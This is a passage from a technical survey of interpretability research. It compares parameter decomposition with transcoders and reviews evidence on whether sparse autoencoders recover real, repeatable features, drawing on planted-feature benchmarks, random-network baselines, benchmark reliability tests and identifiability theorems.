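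Bushnaq and colleagues want decompositions to be more robust but argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. As with fixed probes, interference in superposition mostly cancels in typical cases but not in the worst case. An adversary can remove the negative contributions of inactive mechanisms and keep the positive ones, so even a correct decomposition would fail. They haven't settled how robust a decomposition should be.

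Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. One attention layer has a subcomponent for the word "it" and another for conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Several heads in this layer attend to the previous token. Researchers would usually study each head separately, but a pair of subcomponents spread over all six heads appears to be responsible for this behaviour. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents from the same matrix had little effect. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed which emoticons the model predicts by manually editing a single subcomponent.

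This took a lot of computation for such a small model. The subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, roughly four times as many as the weights they describe. The network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model, and it trained on 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the language model. Training the importance network alone therefore took about twice as much computation as training the language model, and the method also runs the language model several times at each step.

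### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used each type to replace all four MLP blocks at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents can write to several later layers. For the same number of active parts, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than either type did, however the team counted the parts. But the transcoders were trained to reconstruct each layer's activations, while parameter decomposition was trained directly on the model's output and on 26 times as many tokens.

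Parameter decomposition lost its advantage when the transcoders were trained on the output as well. For example, one set of transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for parameter decomposition. But transcoders trained this way could fail under conditions they hadn't trained on. Some had trained with the original model's activations as input, and the loss rose by about 3 when they instead received activations containing errors from earlier replacements. The loss for parameter decomposition rose by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested. This supports the claim that parameter decomposition captures more of the original computation, since its pieces run inside the original architecture.

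The methods differ most clearly in how they respond to extra capacity. Transcoders with more latents used nearly all of them. In parameter decomposition, the number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold. In a small ordinary transcoder, 57% of the latents had several close matches in a transcoder eight times as wide, a sign that the larger one had split them. The figure for parameter decomposition was 2.7% over the same eightfold range.

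Subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of standard transcoders. In one test, a language model saw several passages that activated a given subcomponent or latent and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. The two scored about equally well once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

Standard transcoders were more repeatable than subcomponents. Across random seeds, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 for transcoder directions and about 0.5 for the input and output directions of subcomponents. Runs can therefore find different subcomponents even when the number they find is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, but the low similarity could also mean that training stops at imperfect solutions.

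### From subcomponents to modules

A subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, so a mechanism that reads the word "dog" in one layer and acts on it in another needs at least two. In the toy networks, the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For the language model, they used an algorithm that starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges groups when this shortens a description of which ones are important on each token. The cost of a grouping is

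s₁(log₂ k + α·r₁) + s₂(log₂ k + α·r₂) + …,

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important, and rᵢ is its rank. Merging two groups that are usually important together saves the cost of naming both. But whenever only one of them is important, the description has to include the other as well, and α sets the price of this.

α therefore determines what counts as a module. For two equally common subcomponents among 10,000, the formula favours a merger at α = 1 if one is important in at least 13% of the cases where the other is. The threshold rises to 60% at α = 10 and 90% at α = 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analysis, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable without them.

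The merging step also shares a weakness with clustering latents, because it relies on which parts are important at the same time. Importance is better evidence than firing, since it reflects an effect on the output, but two separate mechanisms that are always needed for French text would still end up in one group. The algorithm also compares importance only at the same token, so it can't join the parts of a mechanism that reads one word and acts at a later one, as many attention mechanisms do. Grouping didn't make the results much more repeatable either. The average similarity between runs was 0.32 for groups and 0.28 for single subcomponents.

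## Does a learned dictionary find features that are really there?

A latent with a convincing description could still be an artifact of the method. To test for this, researchers plant known features in artificial data and check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers them. They also randomize parts of the SAE, or apply it to an untrained network, to see whether the usual scores drop.

### Planted features

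*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large standard test of this kind. It generates 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 random feature directions, with about 34 features active in each vector. The most common feature is active in 40% of vectors and the rarest in 0.05%. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

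None of the five SAE designs tested recovered the features perfectly, even though every feature was a direction by construction, as SAEs are designed to assume. Matryoshka SAEs were the best at detecting when features were active, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels scored 0.974, so the vectors contain information that the SAEs miss.

Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, reconstructed the vectors best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, reconstruction by these SAEs improved but recovery got worse. They conclude that the SAEs' more flexible encoder was fitting the interference between features.

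Vafaii and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare their encoder-free method, BeFOND, with these designs. They matched atoms one to one with true directions and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Method | 1,536 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
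| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Matryoshka SAEs lead the standard designs at 768 dimensions but not at 384 or 1,536, so a ranking from one setting may not hold in another. BeFOND also refines its codes over several passes, which suggests that a flexible encoder doesn't have to overfit.

Rare features are much harder to recover. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. The most common feature appeared in one vector in 16, and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The most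 common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature activity in this data, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most of the features.

Vafaii and colleagues explain that rare features take a long time to learn because, under ordinary gradient descent with fixed codes, the average update to an atom is proportional to how often its feature is active. With the frequencies in SynthSAEBench, the slowest part of the dictionary would take at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. The Adam algorithm narrows this gap but doesn't close it. BeFOND compensates for frequency in its updates. After 1,000 updates, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than versions with ordinary atom updates did after 100,000.

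But rarity can't be the only problem. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three (counting those with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to some atom). The data therefore contained enough information to find the dictionary, but most designs didn't recover it.

This test is also unusually crowded. Interference is typically 0.45 times a feature's strength by the rule of thumb √(k/d), compared with 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. But crowding doesn't explain all the disagreement between the two teams. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK again came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The teams used different training settings and recovery scores, so it is unclear which design is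 best even on data with known features.

### Why training can prefer the wrong atoms

Some errors persist no matter how long training lasts, because a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the data as well as the true one while using fewer active latents.

One example is absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire when a specific one does. Suppose "mammal" is the direction (1, 0) and "pig" is (0, 1), so a text about a dog gives (1, 0) and a text about a pig gives (1, 1). If the pig atom is (0.71, 0.71) instead, the dictionary can still reconstruct both texts perfectly, and the pig text needs only one latent, with strength 1.41. An encoder can easily produce this code by computing the mammal latent as the first coordinate minus the second, which is 1 for the dog and 0 for the pig, and the pig latent as 1.41 times the second coordinate.

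In splitting, a single feature becomes several latents. Suppose every text is either news or fiction, and half of each kind mention a dog. A dictionary with three perpendicular atoms for "news", "fiction" and "dog" needs 1.5 active latents per text on average. With a fourth latent, the SAE can have separate atoms for news without dogs, fiction without dogs, news with dogs and fiction with dogs, and needs only one active latent per text. All four latents have accurate descriptions, but none represents "dog" on its own. A wider dictionary can therefore reconstruct better and still match the network's features less well.

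SAEs can also mix features that often occur together, particularly if the sparsity level is wrong. In a simple example, the feature "Christmas" is (1, 0) and "December" is (0, 1). A quarter of texts mention only Christmas, a quarter only December, and half mention both, so the true average is 1.5 features per text. The table shows which pairs of atoms reconstruct these texts best if coefficients can't be negative.

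| Latents allowed | Best atoms |
|---|---|
| One per text | (1, 0) and (0.62, 0.79), or the mirror image |
| 1.5 per text on average | (1, 0) and (0, 1), the true atoms |
| Two per text | The true atoms, tied with many other pairs |

With one latent per text, the average squared error is 0.5 for the true atoms and only 0.11 for the mixed pair. With two per text, the error is no lower for the true atoms than for the others. Reconstruction error singles out the true atoms only at the correct sparsity level, and nobody knows that level for a language model.

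On SynthSAEBench, SAEs that were allowed more active latents missed fewer occurrences of a feature but more often detected it when it was absent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, most SAE designs reconstructed activations slightly better but detected features slightly worse, as would happen if individual latents mixed correlated features.

### When theory guarantees recovery

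Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE with shared encoder and decoder weights, no bias terms and no sparsity penalty. They first prove that when overlapping feature directions form opposed pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error in a wide enough dictionary.

Even then, the codes can be wrong. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first. Another example uses the arrangement of the French, dog and date arrows, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features are missing from the code.

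The encoder causes only part of the error. The three arrows sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation vector unchanged. An ideal sparse solver would therefore return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which is closer but still wrong.

The theorem also seems too strong for the three arrows. If each feature is active half the time at strength 1, making all the shared weights about 10% larger lowers the average error by a fifth, so the true arrows at their original length are not optimal. Scaling the weights doesn't fix the second example, because a latent that is zero stays zero.

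Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery becomes exact as the probability of any feature being active approaches zero, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. Almost every nonempty input then contains a single feature, so there is no interference. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique. Language models are far from this limit, since SAEs typically use dozens of latents per token. Random directions would also fail the overlap condition, because about half of all pairs overlap positively. But these conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and TopK found nearly all of the equally common features in Korznikov and colleagues' data even with 20 active at once.

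### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If SAE scores measure what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each model and on several random versions of it:

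- the model as it was before training
- a copy with random weights that matched the average and spread of the trained ones
- a similar copy that kept the trained word vectors.

As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The scores for random versions were relatively low in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on a one-layer transformer had found a clear difference between trained and random versions. Another earlier study, on chess-playing models, found that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure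 from trained networks than from random ones.

A possible explanation is that a random network still receives real text. It gives the word "dog" the same vector each time, and its random layers may preserve much of that information. A latent that fires on "dog" then has an accurate description, even though the network was never trained. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models it stayed low, with latents tied to one or a few tokens.

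The spread is useful for comparing a trained network with a random one, but it can't measure quality by itself because it was also high in the control, where the latents had no consistent meaning.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one baseline, they froze the atoms at random directions and trained the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's directions at random and trained the atoms. In a third, the atoms could move a little but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tests.

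| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the latents scored 0.88 when the SAE's atoms were kept nearly frozen during training and 0.90 when they were fully trained. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard tests do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance.

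That conclusion is well supported, but training still helps. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The paper's main comparison uses a baseline with nearly frozen atoms for reconstruction and RAVEL, and one with fully frozen atoms for probing. Across designs, layers and two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three runs of each kind, the other comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

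RAVEL averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen atoms' score of 0.55 is therefore close to the score for no effect. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so there was little room for any baseline to score lower.

The nearly frozen atoms come closest to the trained SAE on several scores, but they aren't a clean test of random directions. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of 0.02, so the limit still allows a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature almost certainly lies outside the region the atoms can reach, which rules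 out a close match but not a partial one. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the variance explained to 0.69 and the RAVEL score to 0.68, and it still allowed a similarity of about 0.3 to a perpendicular direction.

Defenders of SAEs could also argue that groups of latents, rather than single latents, carry the meaning. Korznikov and colleagues respond that in their results for five latents, the best baseline trailed the trained SAE by 3–8%. They add that many uses of SAEs depend on labelling or changing single latents, which would not make sense if only groups were meaningful. They describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs as an approach, and recommend training the same baselines alongside any new design.

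### Which scores track real features?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used planted features to evaluate SAE benchmarks. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests, and checked whether SAEs with more accurate atoms scored higher.

Sparse probing tracked the accuracy of the atoms best, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that depended at least partly on features the SAEs could be expected to learn. For rarer features that the SAEs could not be expected to learn, the correlation was weak or negative, as it should be. However, the test becomes too easy with 16 latents. Nearly all the SAEs then scored above 99% on single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

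Two other tests failed. Targeted probe perturbation scores, at the usual setting of ten deleted latents, had a correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy of the atoms. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with ten deleted latents but −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to score worse at the larger setting. Even with ten, a dictionary built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on both tests fell during training when the experimenter deleted 500 latents. These results cast doubt on earlier rankings that relied on the two tests, and Chanin recommends abandoning both.

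Description scores and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not test them against planted features. The missing test matters most for description scores, because random transformers and nearly frozen atoms can also do well on them. Variance explained does reliably separate trained SAEs from frozen ones, but an SAE can explain much of the variance and still miss most of the features.

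Small improvements are hard to detect with any of these tests. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times. Differences between the variants were distinguishable from random variation on only seven of 34 scores: four measures of reconstruction, RAVEL, and two versions of a newer probing test with 113 datasets instead of five. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

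### Features that are curves

These artificial tests all assume that each feature is a single direction, but some features of real networks are circles or other curves. An SAE can still reconstruct these features, but how it does so depends on how many latents it can use.

An SAE that activates only one latent per token needs many atoms to cover the circle of weekdays. With two active latents per token, it can reconstruct every point exactly from four atoms pointing right, up, left and down. For example, a point 30 degrees above the right-hand axis is (0.87, 0.5), so the "right" latent is 0.87 and the "up" latent is 0.5. Each latent is then active on half of the circle, but someone looking at its strongest examples might conclude that it represents one particular day.

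Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls the first solution shattering and the second compact capture. Goodfire's researchers trained an SAE on artificial spheres, rings and other shapes, and found both solutions, as well as an intermediate case called dilution, in which neighbouring points share some of their latents. They observed dilution in real language models. For example, one latent at one end of a temperature curve represented cold weather, and another at the opposite end represented extreme heat. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but neither shows that the model arranges temperatures along one continuous shape.

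Latents like these respond to something real, but the dictionary determines the boundaries between them. A wider or sparser SAE would divide the same curve differently. To recover whole shapes, the Goodfire researchers cluster latents whose activity is statistically related and examine the space each cluster spans. They found several curves in Llama 3.1 8B this way, although they expect architectures designed to find such shapes to work better.

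### What the reconstruction leaves out

The fully trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' study left about 15% of the variance unexplained in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 20% in Llama-3-8B. The unexplained part could contain rare features, pieces of curves, or activity that isn't sparse at all, so it doesn't by itself show that language models store some information as something other than sparse sums of directions.

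The artificial data vectors were exact sparse sums, yet the SAEs still left about 29% of the variance unexplained when frequencies varied. Missing features can't account for all of this error. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, they made up almost 99% of all feature activity, yet TopK explained no more variance than the other designs. Most of its error must then have come from inaccurate codes for features it had found. In a real model, nobody can separate this kind of error from missing features or from structure that a sparse dictionary can't represent.

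## Do independently trained dictionaries find the same features?

Without knowing the model's true features, researchers can check a dictionary by training a second one and comparing the atoms. Two complete dictionaries would match. If they differ, each has either missed some features or divided the same activations differently.

### Why two runs can disagree

Two dictionaries can contain identical atoms and still describe an activation vector differently. In the three-feature example, a1 + a2 equals −a3, so if coefficients can be negative, a French text about a dog can be coded as either (1, 1, 0), meaning "French and dog", or (0, 0, −1), meaning "the opposite of date".

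The choice of atoms can be ambiguous too. Suppose some activations are spread evenly over every direction in a plane. As with the circle of weekdays, four atoms pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point, but so can the same four turned by 30 degrees. Both sets give the same loss, so which one training finds depends on the random starting weights. Even when one dictionary has the lowest loss, training may settle on a different one, because an SAE's loss has many local optima.

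### How often latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers matched latents one to one and counted a match only if the encoder rows and the atoms both gave the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this strict rule, which Ghosh and colleagues later adopted.

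The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in another run fired on characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find, although latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average.

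Two studies used a looser matching rule that compares only atoms and lets several atoms share a partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) compared three runs on Pythia-70M.

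| Study | SAE | Where a latent needs a match | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | One other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | One other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, 64 active | At least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, 64 active | Both other runs | 64% |
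| Lim and colleagues | The same, 128 active | Both other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | The same, 256 active | Both other runs | 3% |

Published results also use other measures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity between each atom and its best match, and the share of atoms with a match above 0.7, alongside Paulo and Belrose's stricter measure. But one-to-one pairing seems to matter little, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched latents when they switched to it.

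Width and sparsity matter more. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents. Pythia-70M has 512-dimensional activations, so with 256 active latents, sparsity hardly restricts which atoms can reconstruct a vector. Most latents in those SAEs also rarely or never fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

In all three studies, every run received its data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes runs easier to match, so fully independent runs might agree less.

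Longer training reduces the share of unstable features, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues gives one reason more data may not be enough. It guarantees that a run on part of the data will converge to the same dictionary as a run on all of it, but only if the objective has a single best dictionary and training finds it.

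Stability also depends on the SAE design. At about 60 active latents, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 81% of latents as stable in ReLU SAEs, 62% in JumpReLU and 52% in TopK. However, the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance, and when Vafaii and colleagues compared designs on planted features, ReLU had the least accurate atoms. High repeatability therefore doesn't imply accuracy. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not they match any features.

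Low repeatability is still a useful warning. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many had high description scores. Repeatability can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones when description scores do not.

### What stable and unstable latents look like

In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Descriptions of unstable latents were more often about spelling or punctuation, and 39% of them included the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their lower activity, but this still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones.

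The unstable atoms occupied a similar region in every run. They varied mostly within about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable atoms. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run did almost as well in another. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms also captured most of the variation that another run's main directions captured in its own unstable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often find the same region but represent it with different axes, as in the example of the plane.

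Two subspaces that each span 60% of the dimensions would overlap considerably by chance, so the classifier result is more convincing than the overlap alone.

They also tested the explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time. So a shared plane can make latents unstable, but probably not only because runs choose different axes within it. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine similarity above 0.7 about 25% of the time, so if each run had spread even ten atoms around the plane, about 95% of them would have had a match in another run. Either each run placed very few atoms in the plane, or the learned atoms also pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues say the mechanism need not explain every unstable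 latent.

Lim and colleagues looked for statistics from a single run that predict whether an atom will recur in other runs. The best single predictor was crowding, an atom's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded atoms were more likely to recur, contrary to the researchers' expectation that isolated atoms would recur most because every run would have to find them. Given one stable and one unstable atom, crowding identifies the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Combining six such statistics raises this to 87%.

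An atom in a crowded region could be matched to the wrong neighbour, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fired together. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match, so the matches seem to be real.

### Stable atoms and stable codes

An analyst who uses a sparse code to interpret a text needs both the atoms and the code to be repeatable. Nelson and colleagues therefore call an SAE nearly identifiable only if independent runs on unlimited data would give almost the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign.

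A counterexample with four atoms in one plane proves that repeatable atoms don't guarantee repeatable codes. The atoms could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Two encoders could therefore use the same dictionary and reconstruct this vector equally well without sharing any active latents. The counterexample is extreme because all the atoms in the dictionary lie in a subspace with only k dimensions, where k is the number of active latents. It doesn't show that trained dictionaries have this problem.

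The restricted isometry property would rule out such cases, but nobody can check it for every combination of atoms in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an approximate version that covers only combinations that occur. For any two inputs, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. The four atoms fail this condition if one input uses the first pair and another uses the second, because some nonzero combinations of the four sum to zero.

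Their main theorem covers two SAEs that satisfy this condition and have a small reconstruction error on almost every input. If the data are rich enough, the two have nearly the same atoms and codes, and the remaining differences vanish as the error approaches zero. Rich enough means that

- for every atom, some pairs of inputs have only that atom in common
- any two atoms can occur in separate inputs that share no atoms
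- the strengths of atoms that occur together vary freely, not in fixed proportions.

The original third condition was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found this after publication had been agreed, while translating the proof into the proof-checking language Lean, and corrected it.

They then modified the TopK SAE in three steps, first allowing negative coefficients, then adding a penalty for overlap among each input's 2k highest-scoring latents, and finally replacing the one-step encoder with one that makes five passes. The table shows how well pairs of runs agreed. The first number in each cell is the average cosine similarity of paired atoms. The second is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

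| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (an image model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| With the five-pass encoder as well | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

The second row shows the gap between atoms and codes most clearly. On artificial data, the atoms agreed well across runs, but the runs shared only about half of their active latents by this measure. When Nelson and colleagues used a separate solver to find the codes for the same dictionaries, this agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.91, so the encoder caused most of the disagreement. The large improvement over plain TopK is less meaningful because the features in this data were negative as often as positive, and a TopK SAE with one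 latent per feature can't represent both signs.

The modifications helped less on real activations. With 40 active latents per token, two TopK runs on Pythia-160M shared about 23, and allowing negative coefficients raised this to about 31. In this model, the benefit of merging opposite atoms seems to have outweighed the ambiguity that negative coefficients create. The five-pass encoder reconstructed activations best but was less repeatable than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training settles on different solutions in different runs. Their theorem is also of little use here because it requires a small error, and these SAEs failed to reconstruct about 15–18% of the squared length of a typical Pythia-160M vector.

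### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask what would follow if the linear representation hypothesis were exactly true. They assume that every text's vector is a sum of at most K of M atoms with nonnegative strengths, and that no sparse combination of atoms comes close to cancelling out. They also assume that every combination of K atoms occurs, with freely varying strengths.

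Under these assumptions, they prove that any dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly needs at least K active atoms on some text. If it has M atoms and never uses more than K, it is the true dictionary with its atoms in a different order. If it has fewer than M atoms, it needs at least 2K active atoms on some text. This result is broader than classical uniqueness theorems, which compare only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

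The last part of the proof links each true atom to the atoms in the other dictionary that combine to form it. If each true atom requires fewer than 2K of these, a theorem about matchings shows that every true atom can be paired with a different atom in the other dictionary, which must therefore have at least M atoms.

The assumption that every combination occurs is hard to defend for language. With a million atoms and K = 50, there are more than 10²³⁵ combinations, and many would make no sense in a single text. Levine lists a related open problem, which is to determine when the best dictionary keeps features that tend to occur together as separate atoms and when it merges them.

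Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, provided that it has the right sparsity and nearly the lowest possible error, and that no two atoms always occur together. In a dictionary with m atoms, the theorem guarantees recovery of atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries have a smaller T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

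The guarantee is very weak in practice, so the theorem is mainly useful as a source of predictions to test. Suppose there are a million features with frequencies like those of words, where the r-th most common is 1/r times as frequent as the first. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, T(m) is then about 5.5 times the frequency of the most common feature, so the theorem guarantees nothing even if C is 1. The formulas in the proof give a C of more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ for K = 32. Peng and colleagues say the bound isn't tight, and their SAEs recovered far more atoms in simulations than it guarantees.

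### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that represent a whole text as one vector. If larger dictionaries keep the common latents and add rarer ones, the latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. When the researchers compared latents by direction, 73% of those in the 4,096-latent dictionary for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing activations instead gave 60% and 66%.

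The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of training collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components. However, eight of the ten possible pairs of collections share some data. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because components with similar variance can easily mix when the data change.

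The third prediction is that a general latent, such as one for "words starting with a", may break up as a dictionary grows but should return once there are enough latents for both the general feature and the specific ones. This happened in the Gemini dictionaries. The best latent for "a" caught 96% of test words starting with "ab" at 512 latents, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072. But the larger SAEs also had more active latents, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same number. The cause may therefore have been too few active latents rather than too small a dictionary.

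### Do these results conflict with the seed studies?

The 70% match rate between widths and the 30% rate between seeds can both hold because they describe different latents. About 2,900 latents persisted from the 4,096-latent dictionaries, equivalent to 2% of the largest dictionary, and common features were more likely to persist. The 30% figure covers all the latents in a dictionary of about 131,000, including the rarest. Most latents in a large dictionary could therefore vary from run to run even if the same common ones always appear.

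In the SAEs for text embeddings, the number of active latents was 1–4% of the number of dimensions, compared with at least 12.5% in the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M. Greater sparsity leaves fewer ways to describe the same vector. A vector for a whole text may also contain less information about spelling and punctuation, which many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 represented. Matching rules probably explain less of the difference in results. Requiring each matched atom to have only one possible partner lowered the overlap between training collections only slightly, from 26–59% to 25–57%.

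Agreement between models is lower. In the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 latents, or 8%, had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more with those of a latent in the other dictionary. Some of these latents responded to quite specific topics, such as mechanical bearings and half-angle identities in trigonometry. Such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance.

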